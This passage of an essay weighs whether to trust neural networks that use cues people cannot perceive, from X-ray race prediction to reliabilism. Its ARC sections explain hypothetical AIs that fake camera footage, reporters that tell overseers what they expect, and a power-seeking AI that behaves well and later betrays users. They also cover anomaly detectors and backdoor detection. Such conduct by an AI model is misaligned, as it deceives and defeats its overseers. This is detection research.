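Mouton and colleagues also compared normal networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features, on both the original images and versions with added noise, blur and similar faults:

| Images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
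| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Non-robust features therefore behaved like the scanner marker in the hospital example, improving predictions in familiar conditions and worsening them in others. On the pneumonia images, however, non-robust features still worked well after corruption. All the images were tiny and the corruptions were artificial, so the results may not carry over to differences between real hospitals.

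Imperceptible patterns can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary network was wrong and an adversarially trained one right on 4.3% of 50,000 photographs, while the reverse held for 10%. Any two networks disagree sometimes, but removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the photographs that only it had got wrong. When they transplanted the fine detail from these photographs into others, the network repeated the original mistake only 0.17% of the time, which indicates that the detail was misleading only in combination with the rest of its own picture.

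### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner argues that some useful patterns that people cannot perceive may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction of an instrument or model with the world. Much of this debate overlooks that possibility and assumes that a pattern is either a real property of the things in the picture or random noise. An artefact can help people make predictions, but it misleads anyone who takes it for a property of the thing they are studying.

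The Doppler shift is one of Buckner's examples. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. Suppose the horn vibrates 400 times a second, the train moves at 34 metres per second and sound travels at 340. A person beside the track hears 400 × 340/(340 − 34), or about 444 vibrations a second, as the train approaches, and 400 × 340/(340 + 34), or about 364, as it moves away. A listener who didn't know about the effect might think the driver had changed the note.

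Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed, *v*. If *r* is the higher pitch divided by the lower one, then

$$r=\frac{340+v}{340-v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=340\times\frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

Here *r* is 374/306, or about 1.22, which gives a speed of 34 metres per second. The listener doesn't need to know the horn's true pitch. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

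The Gibbs overshoot arises when people approximate a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum of the first five waves rises to about 1.18 just after the jump, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, the peak is much closer to the jump but still about 1.18 high. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner imagines a doctor analysing a heart's electrical signal. The overshoot might help the doctor time the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

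Whether people should use an artefact therefore depends on their purpose and on whether they know where it came from. For example, early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers could reduce once they had traced them to the spacing of one operation in the neural network.

Nobody has a comparable account of non-robust features in general, and Buckner warns against dismissing them all as artefacts. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people, with three, cannot. Those contrasts may explain a mating display. A network might likewise detect something real that people miss.

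One way to tell the difference is to intervene. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of a particular forest regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. During that period, the aura perfectly predicted being in the forest, but taking medicine to stop it would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if scientists could use a pattern found by a network to make a protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact. Buckner adds that this test may be too strict for some sciences, and people can't use it unless they know how to change the pattern.

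### Green, grue and features without names

The underlying problem is one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction, which Buckner applies to neural networks. Suppose something is "grue" if it is green before the start of 2100 or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds in 2100. The riddle is why scientists expect green ones.

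The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself show that the word is artificial. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before 2100 or green after it, would define "green" as grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards. To them, "green" would be the word that depends on a date. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it to classify things and justify predictions, though that history might have been arbitrary.

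Nakkiran makes a similar point about the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a feature could match "has a tail" on every picture a camera would produce, but give the opposite answer on slightly altered pictures. No one could tell from ordinary pictures which of the two a network had learned.

On Goodman's view, a feature that only a machine can detect starts at a disadvantage because it has no history in human practice. It could become entrenched if scientists used it successfully for decades, but its entrenchment would not explain why it worked.

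W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people's sense of which things are similar, because ancestors who noticed useful similarities were more likely to survive. This gives people some reason to trust the categories that seem natural to them, but the reason is stronger for colours and animals than for proteins or X-rays, which our ancestors never had to classify by sight. People's failure to see a pattern in proteins or X-rays is therefore only weak evidence against it. But the argument doesn't support a neural network's sense of similarity either, since that comes from its design and training data.

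Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever categories worked best in well-confirmed theories. Buckner thinks Quine would therefore probably have accepted features that only machines detect, if they led to better prediction and control. But explanations using such features might never give people a sense of understanding.

### Race in X-rays

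*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* is the best-known medical case of information that a network can use but experts cannot find. The study used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, along with other kinds of scan. It treated race as a social category, as reported by the patients. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could identify race from such images.

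The table shows how well each kind of information identifies Black patients, using the AUC, the same measure as for the pneumonia models. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the training collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
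| Recorded diseases | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The researchers tried to locate the cue. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears, left the AUC at about 0.95. In most cases, models performed nearly as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. Models trained on images containing only fine detail still worked even when radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Models also performed well when all their images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between machines are unlikely to be the main explanation.

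Some of the evidence was less clear. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, so disease may have contributed. An earlier study of 1,296 patients by Jabbour and colleagues had found an AUC of only 0.66, which the researchers thought might be because its model was trained differently.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound videos, reached a different result. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. Its experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

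The same explanation might apply to part of the X-ray result. The recorded characteristics predicted race poorly, but an X-ray shows a person's build in far more detail than a body mass index. A network could combine many small differences that hospital records leave out, and the X-ray researchers accepted that a combination of features might partly explain the result.

The X-ray cue also shows that a feature can be imperceptible without being fragile. Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features by their fragility, but models could still identify race from noisy X-rays with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80, and from blurred ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. Making a network resistant to small changes in its input would therefore not guarantee that people could see the features it uses.

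The study showed that information about race is available to a diagnostic model, but not that any particular diagnosis depends on it. This makes such models hard to judge, because doctors can't approve or reject a cue they can't see, and nobody knows how to edit an X-ray so that only the cue for race changes. The researchers doubted that engineers could remove the information, and recommended comparing a model's performance across patients of different races, sexes and ages, which doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

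## Sameness with trusted cases as the criterion

The last criterion compares the process behind a new answer with the process behind answers people already trust. It doesn't require anyone to identify the features a model uses, so it could apply even when the model relies on cues people can't perceive. Alignment researchers developed the idea for AI systems that may work out things their users can't check.

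### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has cameras and many anti-theft devices that are too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after a possible sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

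This works as long as the video shows what is happening. But the search could also find actions after which the diamond is gone but the cameras still show it, because people would rate that video just as highly. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the fact that the cameras were no longer reliable. It would then contain information that people need but can't see in the video.

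An obvious solution is for engineers to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge with confidence, and hope that it also answered correctly about scenes that people can't follow.

### Translating and simulating

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

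The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond:

| Scene | Truth | Human label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft that people can't detect | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only safe diamonds and obvious thefts, both reporters match every label, so training does not favour the translator. Adding undetectable thefts makes training favour the simulator. If people misjudge 20 scenes out of 1,000, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 980. The student models that copied their teachers' consistent mistakes were trained under similar conditions.

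The simulator also fails the truth test from the discussion of counterfactuals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) compares two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The simulator has to give the same answer in both.

Better labels help only up to a point. The vault's operator knows what they were trying to do, so they can correctly label scenes that would mislead an observer. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates a more careful observer who considers everything the operator might have done. AI assistants could improve people's understanding further, but a reporter could then imitate the better-informed people. It would still fail wherever the predictor relied on facts that none of them had learned.

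Engineers could instead favour the simpler reporter, since a simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the more those concepts differ, the longer the dictionary gets. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the entry for "person" might be more complicated than a model of human reasoning.

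In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would produce a translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found a counterexample to each of the main types. One type penalized a reporter if its answer changed a lot when the world changed a little. In a series of thefts, each slightly quicker than the last, one is eventually too quick for the camera to catch. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the simulator then switches from "no" to "yes", although the diamond is gone every time. But small changes in the world are hard to measure. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" changes its internal state very little but may reverse what it represents.

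These counterexamples describe possible cases, not typical ones, because ARC was looking for a method that would work however the predictor represented the world. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### When the model's concepts differ from ours

A translator needs concepts to translate. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts what societies will do without representing the beliefs of individual people. They worry more about models whose internal workings don't divide into anything people would recognize as concepts. One proposed remedy is for people to adopt whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions and then do the labeling of scenes themselves. But the best picture might not include diamonds or thieves, in which case people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer the original question.

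Even when a correct translation exists, training may find a wrong one, because it rewards any interpretation of the predictor's activity that matches the teacher's answers. Suppose the predictor contains a million yes-or-no quantities unrelated to the diamond, each equally likely to be yes or no in any scene. With 10 labelled scenes, about 977 of them (1,000,000/2¹⁰) will match every label by chance. With 30 scenes, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

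More scenes therefore remove accidental matches, but not a quantity such as "the camera shows a diamond", which matches the teacher's answers for a systematic reason. Likewise, the network that misread handwritten digits but got their sums right had an interpretation that made every label true. To choose between interpretations, engineers need to check how the predictor produces its output as well as whether the reporter's answers match the labels.

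### The usual reason

Christiano proposed a way to do this without a dictionary in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). It has three steps:

1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model comes to predict a diamond in those scenes.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new scene, check whether the same explanation applies.

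For example, the explanation might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, which keeps reflecting light the same way. If a thief replaces it with a perfect fake, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails, because the original arrangement is no longer there.

In general terms, *f* is a function that turns an input into a number, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear. *D* is the trusted set and *x*\* is the new input. The method starts from the deviation

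$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

where the second term is the average of *f* over the trusted set. It then measures how much of the deviation comes from the same reasons that make *f* vary within *D*. What matters is how the model handles the input. A strange input can therefore pass, and an ordinary-looking one can fail.

In the hospital example, the three-feature model averages the exposure, the symptom and the scanner marker, so a patient with an exposure of 0, a symptom of 0 and a marker of 3 gets a prediction of 1. The average prediction is 0, so the deviation is 1, and all of it comes from the marker.

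If the trusted cases come from a ward where the marker is always 0, only exposure and symptoms make their predictions vary. The usual explanation then accounts for none of the patient's deviation, and the method flags the patient. If the trusted cases are instead ordinary patients from the original hospital, the marker is one of the usual reasons. The explanation then accounts for the whole deviation and the patient passes, even though the model and the prediction are the same. The method can therefore pass a prediction made for the wrong reason when predictions for the trusted cases use the same shortcut.

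### Does anyone have to understand the explanation?

A computer would compare the new case with the explanation, so nobody would have to read the explanation. This is a large advantage when nobody has a theory of the subject. A computer may also be necessary, because the explanation could be too large for a person to read. In a 2026 comment on former ARC researcher David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a current ARC researcher hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network of the same size.

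But people still need a standard for what counts as an explanation. A list of the trusted inputs and the model's outputs would reproduce everything in *D* but cover nothing else, so the method would flag every new case. "The network calculated the output from its parameters" is true of every case, so the method would flag none. A useful explanation has to be more general than the list and more specific than the statement about parameters. People can't find the right level of generality by measuring how well an explanation fits the trusted cases, because both of these fit perfectly.

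Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition, but he suggested a way to use an explanation that combines several reasons, some of which might be bad. People choose a number, *ε*, that they think is larger than the share of trusted cases with bad reasons. Any group of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases could be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it.

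Suppose the diamond appeared safe in the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because a lock stopped the thief (9.5%), or because a camera was faulty (0.5%). The table shows which reasons the method would flag in a new case:

| *ε* | Nobody tried | Lock held | Camera faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| 10% | Pass | Flag | Flag |

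With *ε* at 1%, a group can leave out the faulty camera and still account for 99.5% of the cases, but it can't leave out the lock, so the method gives the right verdicts. At 0.1%, a group can't leave out the faulty camera, and at 10% it can leave out the lock as well. People therefore need a fairly good estimate of how many of their trusted cases are bad, even if they can't tell which ones.

### A diamond saved by nanobots

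A harder problem arises when the model does something good that it has never done before. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a clever new defence is not one of the usual reasons the diamond is safe. Christiano warned that the method might flag such a defence just as it would flag a falsified video.

He suggested a fix that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains why both sensors look right, whether nobody tried to steal it or a new defence stopped the thief. If someone has falsified both readings, the diamond's safety doesn't explain why they agree. People could therefore check whether the sensors agree for the usual reason, and ignore how the diamond was kept safe. ARC mostly set this fix aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

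Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, considers a more extreme case. A thief sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond, but the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. No nanobots appeared in the trusted cases. The method must decide whether the diamond stayed for the usual reason, and Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this case as usual and falsified cameras as unusual. Others at ARC agreed that the method would raise some false alarms but expected them only in outlandish situations, while Matolcsi thought an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one.

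Widening the definition of "usual" creates the opposite problem. Suppose an AI wants power and behaves well in every trusted case because good behaviour is currently the best way to get it. If it later turns on its users because that has become the better way, it is still acting for the same reason. Christiano had hoped that the two kinds of behaviour would depend on different mechanisms. On the trusted cases, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stayed fixed. During a betrayal, that decision would change. Both descriptions could be true of the same system, so whether the betrayal counts as acting for the usual reason depends on whether people take that reason to be the system's final aim or the steps it takes.

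Matolcsi also describes a later ARC proposal to look for inconsistent predictions. Suppose an AI's plan falsifies two cameras. If engineers could remove half of the plan's actions, the predictor might forecast that only one camera will show the diamond. Removing half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi considers the proposal clever but points out that an honest AI may have to protect the cameras from a thief. Removing half of its actions would then leave some cameras unprotected, and the cameras would disagree, making the honest AI look dishonest.

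ARC also studied an easier problem, in which people already have a slow model they trust and want to detect when a faster one would disagree with it. This gives "abnormal" a definite meaning. But two models can agree without using the same process. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as a search of every possible continuation, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching the parts of one with the parts of the other.

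### Tests with a known second process

Researchers can test simple versions of the idea on models trained to work in two ways. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose did this with two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). If a question came with a name from one group, such as Alice, the model was supposed to answer as well as it could. If the name came from another group, such as Bob, the model was supposed to use a rule that was right only some of the time.

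The trusted cases were easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups. Most of the detectors recorded what the model's internal activity was like on the trusted cases, then scored each test question by how far the activity departed from it. The table gives the detectors' average AUC for telling the two groups of questions apart (guessing scores 0.5), on five tasks for which both models had learned the two ways of answering:

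| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Across all tasks, the best detector that used only trusted cases averaged 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests.

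On some questions, the faulty rule and the proper method give the same answer, so checking the answer can't reveal which one the model used. The criterion is meant for cases like these. Mistral's best detector had an AUC of 0.86 on these questions, slightly higher than its 0.84 on questions where the answers differed. This is good evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal differences in method even when its answers are the same.

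A detector's success is weaker evidence that it detected the faulty rule. In an earlier version of the data, every normal question used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by detecting a different name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names in each group, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. Even with more names, a detector might respond to the model's classification of a name as Bob-like rather than to the rule the model then applies.

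Detectors can also fail because the trusted cases differ from the test cases in some irrelevant way. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUC for Mistral on this set was 0.52. All the hard questions differed from the trusted ones, however the model answered them.

### Which cases depend on the same parameters?

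Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure sameness by making many small random changes to the model's parameters. They record how each change affects the model's error on the trusted cases and on the new case. For the new case, they treat the model's original answer as correct. If the two errors rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same parameters as the trusted ones.

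A simplified X-ray model makes the logic clear. Suppose its score for pneumonia is *a* if the lungs look cloudy, plus *b* if there is a scanner marker. Random changes to *a* and *b* are independent and typically the same size. The table shows the correlation between changes in a trusted case's score and changes in a new case's score:

| Trusted cases contain | New case has only cloudy lungs | New case has only the marker |
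|---|---|---|
| Only cloudy lungs | 1 | 0 |
| Cloudy lungs and the marker | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The method separates the two new cases perfectly when the trusted cases contain only cloudy lungs. But if every trusted case also contains the marker, the two new cases get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, in which someone trains a model to give a particular answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of how well a defence works, across seven types of backdoor and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested.

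These results are much stronger than those for the quirky models, but backdoors should suit the method. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor can stay hidden only if it relies on parameters that have little effect on ordinary answers, which also makes it stand out from the trusted cases. The scanner marker is different because the model uses it for ordinary patients every day. Early evidence suggests that the method also flags unfamiliar kinds of images. A hospital might want to know about those, but the model hasn't necessarily used a bad reason to reach its answer.

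### ARC's position in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers. The account lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the writer can't explain how the method would work. ARC is concentrating on the earlier step of explaining why networks perform well at all.

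Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, agrees about the order of work. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. He still believes explanations would help people define goals by the causes of what they observe, though ARC has done little recent work on this.

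### What has to be fixed first

A better theory of explanation would not tell people which cases to trust. A correct answer is not enough to make a case trustworthy, because the model in the hospital example is usually right at the original hospital while relying partly on the marker. Taking the trusted cases from a hospital that assigns scanners at random would not help either. The marker is unrelated to the disease there, but the model's predictions still vary with it, so the marker would still be one of the model's usual reasons.

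The trusted set has to keep the marker constant, so someone must already suspect the scanners. It also needs enough variation in everything the model should use. If nobody on the trusted ward had been exposed to the pollutant, the method would flag a patient whose prediction was high because of exposure, just as it flagged the patient with the high marker. For an unexplained disease, people may not know which features to vary and which to hold constant. Matolcsi doubts that a set of cases can be diverse enough to prevent constant false alarms and still contain no bad behaviour by the AI.

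People also have to decide how finely to divide the reasons. Suppose 200 different defences each account for 0.5% of the trusted cases, and *ε* is 1%. Any one defence could be left out, so the method would flag every new case, including exact repeats of the trusted ones. If people count all 200 as a single reason, "something stopped the thief", the method flags none of these cases, and it might pass the nanobots too. With an even broader reason, such as "the AI kept the picture looking right", it would also pass a falsified video. The two-sensor repair is meant to separate these reasons without first establishing whether the diamond is there, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real network.

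## Tests that can be run before the mechanism is known

Each of the four criteria depends on knowledge that people studying an unexplained disease may lack, such as a causal diagram or a set of cases they can trust. Some philosophers think this knowledge is often unnecessary, because people are justified in trusting a model that keeps giving correct answers, whatever its reasons are.

### Is a good track record enough?

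This argument draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman developed it after giving up his causal theory of knowledge. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations. They argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow its calculations. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends this view to machine learning.

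Durán thinks a reliable model must tend to give true answers across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so a record of correct answers is not enough by itself. People look for signs of this tendency in the model's technical performance, its connection with established science, and the scrutiny it has survived from other researchers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people "defeasible" reasons, ones that later evidence can overturn, to act on a model's outputs.

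The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and had used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it helped. Acting on plausible theories, on the other hand, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy, people should care more about careful testing than about explanations.

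London also defended the asthma model, which was right about who would die under normal care. It would mislead only someone who used it to answer a different question, such as who would die without intensive care. London would therefore restrict each model to the task it was tested on, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep checking it as conditions change.

Most models, however, have weaker evidence behind them than aspirin did. People learned that aspirin relieves pain by taking it, which is an intervention. A diagnostic model has usually been shown only to match labels in stored data, and it would need the kind of trial London recommends to have evidence like aspirin's.

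A model's track record also covers only conditions like those it has already met. Watson (2022) notes in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that past accuracy doesn't guarantee future success. Buijsman and Durán (2024) describe in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* a neural network that replaced part of a climate simulation. The network was accurate until the sea surface warmed by more than 4°C, which was outside its training data. They accept that reliabilism doesn't specify the range of cases for which a model is reliable, so people have to work this out for each model.

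Sometimes the range is wide enough that this hardly matters. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute AlphaFold2's success to an essentially complete library of the shapes that single sections of protein can take, so a new protein rarely contains an unfamiliar one. But AlphaFold2's accuracy doesn't show how proteins fold. For example, it can correctly predict the shape of a haemoglobin chain without including the iron-containing molecule that the chain needs in nature to hold that shape.

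### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson took a more demanding view in 2007. As Wilde (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, their thesis is that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. One argument for the thesis is that correlations can also arise from chance, bias or a hidden common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. Another is that doctors use causal claims to explain illness, which on Russo and Williamson's view means pointing to a mechanism that exists.

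Smoking is the best-known counterexample to the view that establishing a cause requires knowing its mechanism. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that smoking causes the disease. Jeremy Howick adds that doctors knew soot caused scrotal cancer before anyone had identified the chemical process. Donald Gillies argues that the mechanism linking smoking to lung cancer was still only plausible in 1976, so he proposes a weaker thesis that requires only a plausible mechanism. Wilde objects that anyone who accepts this thesis has to give up the idea that causal claims explain by pointing to a mechanism known to exist.

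Defenders can reply that good population studies are themselves evidence that a mechanism exists, even if they reveal nothing about its details. Wilde doubts that such studies are enough to establish that one exists. But the distinction between a mechanism's existence and its details is useful for an unexplained disease, because people may be able to show that some mechanism connects a feature with the disease long before they know what that mechanism is. To do so, they have to rule out the other explanations for the correlation.

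The thesis also applies only to causal claims, such as the one a hospital makes when it gives patients a drug to lower a protein because a model relied on that protein. It doesn't apply when a hospital uses a model to forecast how many beds it will need.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. In the simplest version, researchers shuffle the labels, train the model again and check that its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it stays higher, something is wrong with the procedure. For example, the training data may contain copies of the test images.

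Durán discusses a model that passed this test and still deserved no trust. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people with no convictions from people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes. The network had an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%.

This is good evidence that the original result did not come from memorizing photographs. But shuffling breaks every link between the photographs and the labels, including any that come from a shortcut. In the hospital example, a model that used only the scanner marker would also pass this test, because the marker is unrelated to the shuffled severities. Durán judges the face network unreliable on other grounds, namely that criminality is a social and legal category and that nothing researchers know about crime supports the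 network's classifications.

Researchers can also remove the supposed signal from the input. The COVID-19 models that performed equally well with the lungs covered failed this test, since they evidently had another source of information. If accuracy falls to chance, the useful information must be in the part that was removed, although the model may be using the wrong feature within it.

The control requires people to know that the remaining data should be uninformative. Suppose researchers in the hospital example remove the exposure and the symptom and retrain the model on the marker alone. Its error would be 2/3, well below the error of 2 from predicting without patient data, showing that the marker carries information about the disease. But a model trained on the symptom alone also has an error of 2/3, so the researchers couldn't use this result to determine which of the two is the shortcut.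 Likewise, someone convinced that type 2 diabetes affects only beta cells might cover those cells, find that a model still worked, and wrongly reject it.

### New environments

Testing a model in new places can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. Pierson's team tested the knee network this way by leaving out one recruitment site at a time. Invariant causal prediction uses the same idea to search for causes.

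The less often a shortcut fails, the more environments researchers need to test. Suppose it works at 90% of the hospitals that might use the model. The chance that it works at all of five randomly chosen hospitals is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the test would miss it more often than not. Researchers would need 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%. Even 29 may be too few if the hospitals aren't chosen at random, since those that share data with researchers may resemble each other. A shortcut that works everywhere, like the patients' posture in Oh and Jin's example, would go undetected no matter how many hospitals were tested.

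A failure can also be ambiguous. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. But these comparisons measured agreement with doctors, so some of the mismatch could be due to differences in medical practice rather than errors by the system.

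### Predictions of a new kind

Researchers who test a model at a new hospital are still testing it on the question it learned to answer. They can set a harder test by working out what else would be true if the model's apparent reason were correct, then checking whether it is. Philosophers call a fact "use-novel" if a theory implies it and the theorist did not use it to construct the theory. Champion explains in *Strong Novelty Regained* that John Worrall and Michael Gardner developed the idea because such facts seem to support a theory more strongly than facts it was designed to fit. Finding out which facts a theorist used is hard, so Gardner suggested counting only those the theorist didn't know. For a neural network, the equivalent is information that was absent from both its training data and its design.

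More data of the same kind may not be enough to separate two theories. Hogg and Villar (2024) write in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* that Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted new observations of the planets as accurately as Kepler's ellipses did. Scientists came to prefer Kepler's account because it fitted with other developing ideas, especially the sun's central position and Newton's theory of gravity. Likewise, in the pea simulation, only a new kind of cross could separate Mendel's theory from the coin rule.

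A successful prediction of this sort counts against theories that merely fit the training data, but not against rivals that make the same prediction. A failed prediction may not be decisive either, because researchers usually need extra assumptions to derive it, and one of those could be false.

### Interventions that separate rival mechanisms

In the protein example, a small experiment could show whether the protein causes the disease, which no number of patient records could do. If doctors raise the protein level to 2, severity will average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6 if the protein is the cause, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1 if it isn't. If they treat ten people and conclude that the protein is the cause when the average severity is above 0.8, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 1% in either case.

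If the protein isn't the cause, the experiment can't show whether the disease raises it or a hidden cause raises both. To find out, doctors could reduce the disease directly. The protein level will fall if the disease was raising it, but not if a hidden cause was. Even then, they would know only the direction of causation, not the steps in between. They would also have to make sure the injection affected nothing else.

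A machine can plan such experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robotic system that studied the functions of yeast genes. Its software represented competing hypotheses in logic and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Its robots ran the experiments, and the software then updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way.

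Researchers can also test whether an existing model predicts the results of interventions. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses large models trained on the gene activity of single cells. These models do not yet predict the effects of disturbing a cell better than simpler methods, and their internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

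### Agreement between models

If models built independently by several teams agree, something they have in common must explain the agreement, and it may be the world they all model. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they are all learning about the same reality. Adversarial examples that fool several networks also suggest that networks learn many of the same features.

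But those shared features include the non-robust ones that worked in familiar medical images and often failed in corrupted ones, so networks can agree on a real pattern and still be unreliable. When Wu and Zhang changed the design of their face network and retrained it, its accuracy stayed about the same. All the versions learned from the same photographs, so this result could not rule out shortcuts in the photographs.

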